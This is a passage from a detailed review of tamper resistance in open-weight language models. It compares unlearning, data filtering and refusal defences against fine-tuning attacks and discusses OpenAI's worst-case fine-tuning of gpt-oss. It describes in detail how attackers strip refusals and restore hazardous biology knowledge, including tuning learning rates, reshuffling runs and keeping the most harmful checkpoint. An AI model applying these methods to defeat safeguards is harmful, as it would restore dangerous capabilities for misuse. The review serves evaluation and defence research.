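To measure recovery, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on equal amounts of biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The model treated with RMU reached that loss in 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The model trained on data filtered to remove only biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million biology tokens. The model trained with gradient masking needed 350 steps and 92 million biology tokens, as did the model trained with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

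These budgets are large for such a small model. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To catch up, the masked and strictly filtered models needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the training corpus contained, while RMU's model needed about a tenth. Gradient masking also slowed learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6%, and this general weakness may explain some of the masked model's resistance to relearning biology. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less fully trained, weakly filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

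### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering requires the developer to label the entire pretraining corpus. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that avoids this labeling. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

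Their first experiment used models with 100 million weights. One was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on only the English tokens. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable, and trained a randomly initialised model the same way. Then they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the best result for the attacker. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised model was about as slow as the English-only model. The results were similar for models that were supposed to know addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division.

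A developer who already had the English-only teacher could simply release it, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models treated by ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU. Students distilled from these teachers relearned much more slowly than the teachers themselves, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the teacher's quality limits the student's. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and its student was also less resistant to relearning.

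Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute. A variant called UNDO uses less by damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairing them by distillation. More noise makes the model more resistant to relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues compared whole relearning curves rather than the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach a threshold, so their results can't be placed on the same scale as those of Shilov and colleagues.

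### Filtering word by word, and training against the subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from training data. A document filter has to keep or discard all of a history article that has one paragraph on the symptoms of plague. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. They tested one version in which the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and another in which a placeholder replaces them.

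The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the matching unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation. If every model got the usual twenty tokens per weight, the largest used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the matching unfiltered model would have to be smaller than any that were trained.

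This slowdown describes how far the model is behind in pretraining compute before any attack, like a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. It doesn't measure how much fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that filtering has about a tenfold advantage over a leading unlearning method under adversarial fine-tuning. The two figures have different baselines, but a model can be thousands of times behind in pretraining compute without being thousands of times harder to fine-tune.

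O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by also mixing false statements about biological threats into the last phase of pretraining. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biology and helped them exploit weaknesses in the test.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success with a simpler method. Glarou and Jaggi adopted much of Rathi and Radford's set-up, including medicine as the knowledge to remove, and pretrained models of four sizes on educational web pages. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which contained 20% of the tokens. This cut was deliberately wide. In a test, it caught 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were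 medical. They then used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples, taking one step of gradient ascent on it every 50 pretraining steps. The ordinary steps in between maintained the model's general abilities. The additional steps used about 2% of pretraining compute.

To measure recovery, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed articles as well as a model of the same size pretrained on the full corpus. For each model, they searched for the attack settings that reached that level fastest. The table gives the budgets in millions of PubMed tokens, averaged over three runs. The last column divides the budget for suppression by the number of tokens used to pretrain the model, about twenty per weight.

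| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression budget as share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

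Glarou and Jaggi found that restoring the knowledge took more fine-tuning after RMU than after document filtering, whereas Shilov and colleagues found that it took far less. The results don't conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data had already been filtered. RMU increased the fine-tuning budget by less than half at every model size. Suppression during pretraining tripled the budget in the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in the largest.

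Suppression had modest side effects. At the largest size, the suppressed model's loss on general web text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. It did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions, but better than the models with token filtering or RMU. Starting suppression later, after 60% of pretraining, made the 521-million-weight model somewhat harder to fine-tune (16 times the filtering budget, up from 13.5) but hurt its biology performance more.

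A model's ignorance before the attack can be a misleading guide to how much fine-tuning restores the knowledge. Training algorithms keep running averages of past adjustments, and the main experiments kept separate averages for pretraining and suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi shared the averages between the two stages in a model with 113 million weights, suppression seemed much more effective, raising loss on PubMed text by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, and the two models' recovery budgets were almost equal, at 1.62 and 1.66 times that of filtering.

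### Twenty times a very small number

A 20-fold increase sounds like strong protection. With the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, restoring the largest filtered model takes

6 × 1.03 × 10⁹ weights × 0.10 × 10⁶ tokens ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Fine-tuning the suppressed model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, the first attack takes six seconds and the second about two minutes. Pretraining the model takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, so the second attack uses about 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi point out how small these budgets are, and every model they tested reached the threshold.

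The ratio is also imprecise because the filtered model recovers in only two or three fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, while the suppressed model takes about 51. The ratio would be about 26 if the filtered model took two steps and 17 if it took three. The anamnesis index is unreliable for the same reason.

Relative to filtering, the compute needed for the attack rises steeply from the smallest model to the largest, which suggests that protection improves with size. As a share of pretraining compute, however, it shows no upward trend. If that share stayed at 0.01% for a model pretrained with 10²⁵ operations, the attack would need 10²¹ operations, or about 2,800 hours on the same processor. That would cost thousands of dollars, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company. Results from four small models can't support this extrapolation, especially since Glarou and Jaggi used weaker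 suppression for the largest and pretrained each model only once.

A more basic problem with the threshold is that a model with a low loss on PubMed articles can predict medical prose, which includes a lot of standard phrasing, but may not be able to answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi checked this in the three smaller sizes by measuring how much probability each model gave to correct answers to medical questions. Before the attack, the filtered model with 521 million weights gave each token of a correct answer about a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Once its PubMed loss had fully recovered, it gave about a fifth, so it had recovered nothing by this measure. The suppressed model rose from about one two-hundredth to a tenth, a large gain that still left it further behind than the filtered model. General question-answering also got slightly worse during fine-tuning,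 which probably explains part of the remaining gap.

The budgets of 0.10 and 2.09 million tokens are therefore what it takes to restore the prediction of PubMed text. Restoring the ability to answer medical questions would take more tokens, and nobody knows whether the ratio between the two budgets would still be 20. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions but matched the token-filtered one.

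This probably also explains much of the gap between these results and those of Shilov and colleagues, who needed 85 million tokens to undo document filtering in a model of similar size, about 700 times the 0.12 million in *DETER*. Their unfiltered reference model had been pretrained on the same kind of biology articles that they used for the test, so a filtered model had a lot to learn before it could match it. Glarou and Jaggi's reference model had learned its medicine mostly from web pages, and a few batches of PubMed text were enough to close the gap on PubMed prose. The attacks also differed, as a single step in the Wikipedia experiment used 260,000 biology tokens, more than the total needed to undo document filtering in *DETER*.

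### Does fast relearning mean the knowledge was still there?

When a small amount of fine-tuning restores knowledge, researchers often take this as a sign that unlearning only hid it. Lee and colleagues provide good experimental support for this interpretation. They compared a formerly bilingual model with a student that started from random weights. The two models gave almost the same outputs and were fine-tuned on the same Korean data, but their weights had different training histories, and only the formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly.

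O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, and the models that relied on it scored higher on questions about biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught the circuit-broken models so much about the subject, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights.

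Relearning speed alone is much weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge, because related knowledge also makes learning faster. A model that has read hundreds of fantasy novels and school stories will learn the plot of Harry Potter faster than one that has read only tax law, even if neither has seen the books. The filtered models in *DETER* reached their threshold in two or three steps after pretraining on very little medical text. They knew plenty of biology and English, and had presumably read the roughly 1% of medical documents that the filter missed. Someone who saw only how fast they learned might wrongly conclude that they had been taught medicine and then had that knowledge suppressed.

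Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. The suppressed models took longer to learn medicine than models trained without most medical text. If relearning time measured only the knowledge left in the weights, the suppressed models would have to contain less medical knowledge than the filtered ones. They may contain slightly less, since suppression could erase what the filtered models picked up from biology text and from medical documents the filter missed. Gradient ascent may also change the network in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question open and suggest comparing the models' internal representations.

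Whether the knowledge is hidden or absent matters a great deal to an attacker who has only part of the information, though it may not matter to one who already has a complete set of training data. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, training on 628 facts brought back others that weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning can't bring back facts a model never learned, so the attacker has to find and supply them all. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting data would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That may therefore be a real obstacle to restoring a filtered model, but it probably overstates the cost of restoring one whose knowledge RMU has only hidden.

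## Why do different tests of the same model disagree?

Defences tend to last far longer in tests by the researchers who propose them than in tests by other people. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on tamper resistance often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outside groups ran the attacks, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. This gap can arise without anyone misreporting a result, because a recovery budget is measured for a particular attack on a particular model, and attacks differ in settings that a paper may mention only in an appendix.

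### How far each step moves the weights

A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model within the budget, and one that is too high wrecks it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried up to five learning rates against ten earlier defences, nearly all of them applied to Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights. They trained each model on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions, six per step, and tested it on another 255. A run ended when the model got more than 60% right, when its general language ability collapsed, or after 510 steps, which is three passes through the questions. The table gives the average number of steps to 60% over three runs for some of the defences. ELM is another unlearning method.

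| Safeguard | Accuracy before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strict data filtering (O'Brien's model) | 40.8% | – | – | over 510 | 126 |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate could truthfully report that RMU withstands more than 500 steps, but at the highest rate the same model fails after about 23. The ranking changes too, since RMU looks much stronger than ELM in the first column of results and about equal to it in the last. The result also depends on the threshold. RMU's model had reached 55.8% when the slowest attack ended, so it would have failed that test too if the threshold had been 55%.

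None of the nine defences other than filtering lasted more than about 70 steps at whichever rate worked best for the attacker. The undefended model needed 10 steps, but it started at 48.2%, so it had less far to go.

Refusals show the same pattern. RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards random noise. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a defended model to comply with such requests at the lowest learning rate, fewer than 10% of its answers were harmful after 2,597 steps, but at the highest rate more than 60% were harmful after 63 steps.

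Even 23 steps may not be the minimum for RMU. In these experiments, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 51 steps, a tenth of the planned run, so the model passed the threshold before the rate reached its full value.

### Luck, code and schedules

Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' own tests on the published versions of RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had tried 28 attacks and claimed that their model resisted up to 5,000 training steps.

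The RepNoise test had used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the most successful run of each raised the score above 60%.

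An average over runs can understate the risk, because an attacker can keep the best run. If an attack works one time in five, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. Those ten runs cost up to ten times as much as one, so the attack's estimated budget should include the failed runs.

The training code also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom programs with a widely used public library, keeping the data and main settings the same, the attacks became more reliable and more successful. The custom programs and the library differed in small ways, such as which tokens counted towards the loss.

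For TAR, they also changed how the learning rate rose and fell during the run, which made a previously erratic attack succeed consistently. The training curves suggest that the original attack was erratic because its first few steps made enormous adjustments, which probably damaged the model. Some of TAR's measured resistance was therefore an artifact of how the attack began. The choice of training text mattered less than one might expect, since fine-tuning on the harmless text whose content TAR was supposed to preserve also restored most of the biology score.

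### Asking the same question differently

Two tests can disagree even before anyone fine-tunes the model. Evaluators usually mark a WMDP question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question. On this test, the first published version of TAR scored about 25%, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a human reader pick out the answer from the model's free text, the score rose above 45%.

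TAR's developers later found that they had accidentally included biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they released a corrected version. The corrected version's score stayed low in both formats, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

Something similar may explain why two research groups report different scores for the undefended Llama 3. Rosati and colleagues measured 51% on their 255 test questions, while Qi and colleagues describe scores just above 60% as close to what the undefended model achieves. Sampling error on 255 questions is about three percentage points, which is too small to easily explain the gap, so the prompt or the marking probably differed. In that case, a model that reached a 60% threshold would have recovered almost completely on Qi and colleagues' test, but would have exceeded the undefended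 model's score on Rosati and colleagues' test.

The choice of test can determine whether a model appears safer or less safe after a safeguard is added. The first version of TAR lowered Llama 3's biology score, but the modified model complied with 58% of the requests on one benchmark of harmful instructions, compared with 22% for the original. Its score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 74% to 1.5%.

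### Training for longer

A defender has to choose a protection before release, but an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested how much this advantage matters. They applied each of six defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then trained the defended and undefended models on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each run made three passes through the examples, or 3,375 steps. With three learning rates, this gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, an automated judge called StrongREJECT scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

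All 72 runs made the model more harmful. The average increase was 0.372 but the smallest was 0.022, so this count combines very different outcomes. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The clearest exception was VAA, which trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly. VAA kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout every run. But this version of Zephyr was much less capable from the start, scoring 42.5% on a set of general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues point out that a longer attack might still break the defense.

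The attack on VAA did more damage on another model, Qwen3. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. Testing only at the end would understate the danger, because an attacker can save the model at intervals and keep the most harmful version.

The length of fine-tuning explains less of the disagreement than the study's title suggests. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of the three passes, over about the same number of tokens as in the undefended model. Many of the defences hardly delayed the attack, so other differences between the tests must partly explain why their developers got better results.

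Each setting had only one run, which is a weakness because shuffling changed the results for RepNoise and TAR. It matters less for a finding that was in the same direction 72 times. The longer runs also repeated the same 9,000 examples, so they can't measure what an attacker would gain from more data. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the attack to see whether it does better, which would mean the evaluator had stopped too soon. This check comes from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and other networks.

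### Searching harder, and keeping the model useful

*TamperBench* ran its automated search on 21 models of up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama 3, with nine kinds of attack on each. It tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, or about 7,500 trials in total. It kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score that didn't lower the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by more than a tenth. Every model had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74.

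They also reran two of the defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the training data. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful training has little effect. On Qwen3-8B, after the team had tuned Booster's settings, harmfulness was 0.07 after the weak attack and at least 0.82 after the strong one. Booster's developers had a weaker attacker in mind than the one in the strong test. The 0.07 may be the relevant figure for a company that sells fine-tuning and screens its customers' data, but a developer who publishes the weights has to plan for 0.82.

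Without a utility constraint, a search for the most harmful model can select a broken one. When the team dropped the constraint, the full fine-tuning attack that scored highest for harmfulness on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, yet the automated judge still rated its answers as harmful. Even relaxing the constraint from 10% to 20% noticeably raised harmfulness in two of the smaller models.

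The baseline for the limit also matters. *TamperBench* compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack, with its defence already in place. The version of Llama 3 protected by TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. The protected model's worst result for harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. That difference could be real resistance, or a weaker model may write less useful answers of every kind.

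Rosati and colleagues used a looser rule. They stopped a run once the model's perplexity on ordinary text had doubled, and counted this as a success for the defence. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so doubling it raises the loss by 0.69. By comparison, the strongest safeguard in *DETER* raised the largest model's loss on general text by 0.01. Some attacks might pass Rosati and colleagues' rule but fail a 10% limit on lost accuracy. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose to 0.521 while general accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. This relative drop of 13% is slightly over the limit, but the model's perplexity probably came nowhere near doubling.

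Step counts are ambiguous when a run can also end because the model collapses. In the relearning table, the undefended Llama and a model with Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, both have an entry of 10 steps at the highest learning rate. By then the undefended model had passed 60%, while the SpecDef model had stopped working.

### Ten thousand steps or 126?

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the table above, their strictly filtered model passes 60% after about 126 steps. Both results are for the same published weights.

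The tests differ mainly in their training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on scientific writing about biological threats and then gave it an exam. Rosati and colleagues trained it on some of the questions from that exam and tested it on others. Training on exam questions teaches the model the exam's format as well as its subject.

O'Brien and colleagues had also screened their tests for shortcuts such as picking the longest answer. Rosati and colleagues used the original questions, on which the filtered model started at 40.8%, and some of those questions rely on the same facts. The filtered model could therefore have improved by using shortcuts, by learning facts shared between the two sets of questions, and by learning to apply ordinary biology it already knew. The experiment can't separate these gains from gains due to new knowledge of the hazardous material.

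The 60% threshold makes this more likely. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the original questions. After 126 steps, the filtered model scored higher than a model trained on all the removed documents. It is very unlikely that 756 multiple-choice questions, six per step, cover more of the subject than those documents did.

The learning rate contributed too. At 10⁻⁵, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. The steps also differed in size. O'Brien and colleagues used about 30,500 tokens per step, while Rosati and colleagues used about 900, assuming a question with its options takes about 150 tokens. The two budgets therefore differ 80-fold in steps and roughly 2,700-fold in tokens.

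The 10,000-step figure is not a general measure of how long the filtered model resists fine-tuning, because that attack did not include training on questions and answers. But the 126-step result is poor evidence that the hazardous knowledge came back. A better test would train both the filtered and unfiltered models on the 1,020 questions, then examine them on questions that share no facts with those and can't be answered through shortcuts. If the filtered model still caught up with the unfiltered one within a few hundred steps, there would be reason to seriously doubt the claim of resistance.

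### 300 million tokens or 0.1 million?

The second disagreement is about filtering in general. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens to undo document filtering in *DETER*.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject filtered out | Biological threats | Biological threats | Medicine |
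| Training text | Scientific writing on the subject | Questions from the test's own exam | Medical articles |
| Test | Exam questions, shortcuts reduced | Other questions from the same exam | Predicting unseen medical articles |
| Threshold | None, stopped after 10,000 steps | 60% correct | Loss of an unfiltered model |
| Tokens | 305 million | Roughly 0.1 million | 0.10 to 0.13 million |

The 305 million figure is a lower bound because an attack ended there, whereas 0.1 million is the point at which a model crossed a much easier threshold.

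After 120,000 tokens of fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 521 million weights had fully recovered on medical articles, as measured by loss, but had not improved on medical questions. A researcher measuring loss would conclude that filtering had failed, while one using questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would conclude that the attack had not yet had any effect.

Differences in model size explain less. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on far more text, and measuring each budget as a share of pretraining tokens (about 0.055% in their study and 0.0005% in *DETER*) cuts the gap from 3,000-fold to about 100-fold. But in *DETER*, the budget for undoing filtering fell slightly as the models became nine times larger, so there is little reason to expect that size alone would raise it much in even larger models. The two studies used similar numbers of tokens per step, about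 30,000 and 41,000.

In both fast recoveries in the table, the evaluators trained and tested on the same kind of text, and in the slow case they did not. This difference is probably the largest single cause of the gap, but matching the text doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment used matching text and still took 85 million tokens.

### What makes a recovery budget comparable

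An evaluator who publishes a budget should identify the exact version of the model, since two releases of TAR behaved quite differently. The evaluator should also run the same attack on an undefended version for comparison.

Readers need to know what kind of text the model was fine-tuned on, how many distinct examples and total tokens the training used, and whether the text shared a format or any questions with the test. They also need to know whether the attack changed all the weights or only adapters, and how many learning rates, schedules and random orderings the evaluator tried. The evaluator should report the best run alongside the spread of the others and the cost of the whole search.

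For the test, the report should give the prompt format, the marking method, the score before the attack, the threshold, and how often the evaluator checked the score. It should also state whether each run ended because the model reached the threshold, the budget ran out, or the model became too damaged to count as usable. The utility constraint defines how much damage is too much, so the evaluator has to specify its limit and the model it is relative to.

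Most of this fits in a few lines. Rosati and colleagues' result for the filtered model could be reported as: "The strictly filtered model with 6.9 billion weights started at 40.8% on 255 WMDP biology questions and passed 60% after an average of 126 steps of training on about 756 other questions from the same exam. This was the faster of two learning rates, with three runs at each, and perplexity on general text had not doubled." A reader would then want the matching figure for O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. If that model also needed about 100 steps, filtering would have added almost no protection against this attack, and if it needed 10, filtering would have made the attack about twelve times as long.

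## How far does capability rise when an evaluator spends heavily on fine-tuning?

Recovery budgets show how little training an attacker needs. To find out how much an attacker with plenty of money and skill could gain, an evaluator has to spend heavily on fine-tuning and see where the scores stop rising. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores most where it had refused to answer, and hardly improved its hacking.

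### A rich attacker with OpenAI's tools

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on processor time, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That inability must stem largely from a lack of skill and data, because the budget would cover a substantial share of the processor time needed. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger version, which the team attacked, took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At $3 an hour, that is about $6.3 million, so an attacker with $1 million could pay for roughly a sixth of it.

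The team continued reinforcement learning on a near-final copy of the model, using the system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found that browsing raises scores on biology tests. The training data combined public and in-house biology questions with laboratory protocols containing planted errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training. Choosing the stopping point on the final test would have inflated the score, since the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

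They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. In biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, and also compared the results with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these three models, which had no browsing tool in OpenAI's own tests.

### Before and after

| Test | Expert score | Release model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model against o3 |
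|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology questions | about 20% | 0%, because it refused | above the experts | lower |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% to 80% | within that range | within that range | one point higher |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | below the experts | below the experts | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below the experts | below the experts | lower |
| Professional capture-the-flag | none | below o3 | slightly higher, within the margin of error | three points lower |
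| Cyber ranges, no hints | none | 0% | 0% | equal, at 0% |

The tacit-knowledge test covers things that people usually learn in the laboratory or from colleagues. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave a score of 80%. The 80th-percentile score for TroubleshootingBench is less reliable because it comes from twelve experts answering 52 questions, which makes it roughly the score of the third-best expert. A model's score on those questions also has a sampling error of about seven percentage points.

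The one-point lead over o3 also means little. For the model card, OpenAI tested the release version of gpt-oss instead of the near-final one, and o3 came first on that test too. SecureBio ran four more biology tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and was indistinguishable from all three of the other open-weight models on the long-form questions. It scored clearly higher than those three on TroubleshootingBench, but so did gpt-oss before fine-tuning.

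Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. Neither helped with hacking. The release model had never refused the hacking tests, and the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Its remaining failures were mostly general, such as poor use of time and tools.

The team also tried methods other than reinforcement learning. Taking a majority vote among several copies of the model did not improve its answers on the tacit-knowledge test. In cybersecurity, they fine-tuned it on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and separately had it choose among several next actions at each step. None of these methods added more than four points.

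Simply trying again could help more. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of challenges solved within k attempts as

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt needs 14 attempts to reach 75%. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, it needs about 170. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, they estimated 367 attempts. OpenAI describes running 16 attempts per challenge, so if the team fitted the curve to those, the estimate extrapolates more than twentyfold. They think that many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code offline, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

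Repetition matters for the cyber ranges too. If OpenAI gave each range 30 trials, as the model card suggests, then zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of almost 10% per trial. (Wallace and colleagues imply that some models solved a range when given hints, whereas the model card reports that none did.)

### How the result entered the release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, as did the finding that other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss in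 biology.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion against the scores, because OpenAI has not said which scores would count as High capability. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

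o3 is therefore the best available comparison, and OpenAI had judged it to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, so it should be below High as well. However, METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much of the reassurance about gpt-oss thus depends on its weakness at debugging protocols, which might partly reflect a shortage of good training data. OpenAI tried to fix this by having o3 insert errors into existing protocols, but these may differ from the errors people make in laboratories.

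METR's recommendations improved this part of the test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. But reviewers could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to let the model pick the best of several attempts in every test, expecting little further gain.

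Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, called the exercise a "first of its kind safety analysis", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers estimated potential harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. A refusal rate of 99% is little evidence of what the model can do once someone has trained the refusals away. OpenAI also removes refusals when testing some closed models, including ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

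### Why the true ceiling may be higher

Even a well-resourced team can try only a few attacks, so its best score is a lower bound on what is possible. OpenAI describes its own hacking scores as lower bounds.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attack might be improved. Their training sets were small and left gaps. The hacking challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used basic tools, although other researchers have got better results by having one agent track the plan and delegate parts of it to others. They also did not pretrain the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

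They have some evidence that this last step would not bring an easy improvement. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training o4-mini, a closed model. The two models are about equally good at general science and mathematics. After the same training to remove refusals, they also did about equally well in biology. But halving the text is a much milder change than removing it, and the comparison involves only two models, which may differ in other ways.

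METR mentions another case that the test does not cover. A biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which a malicious user could then adapt without paying for the retraining. Training methods will also improve while the published weights remain available.

Few attackers have anything like OpenAI's training system or staff, though, so the same score may overestimate what most of them could achieve soon after release.

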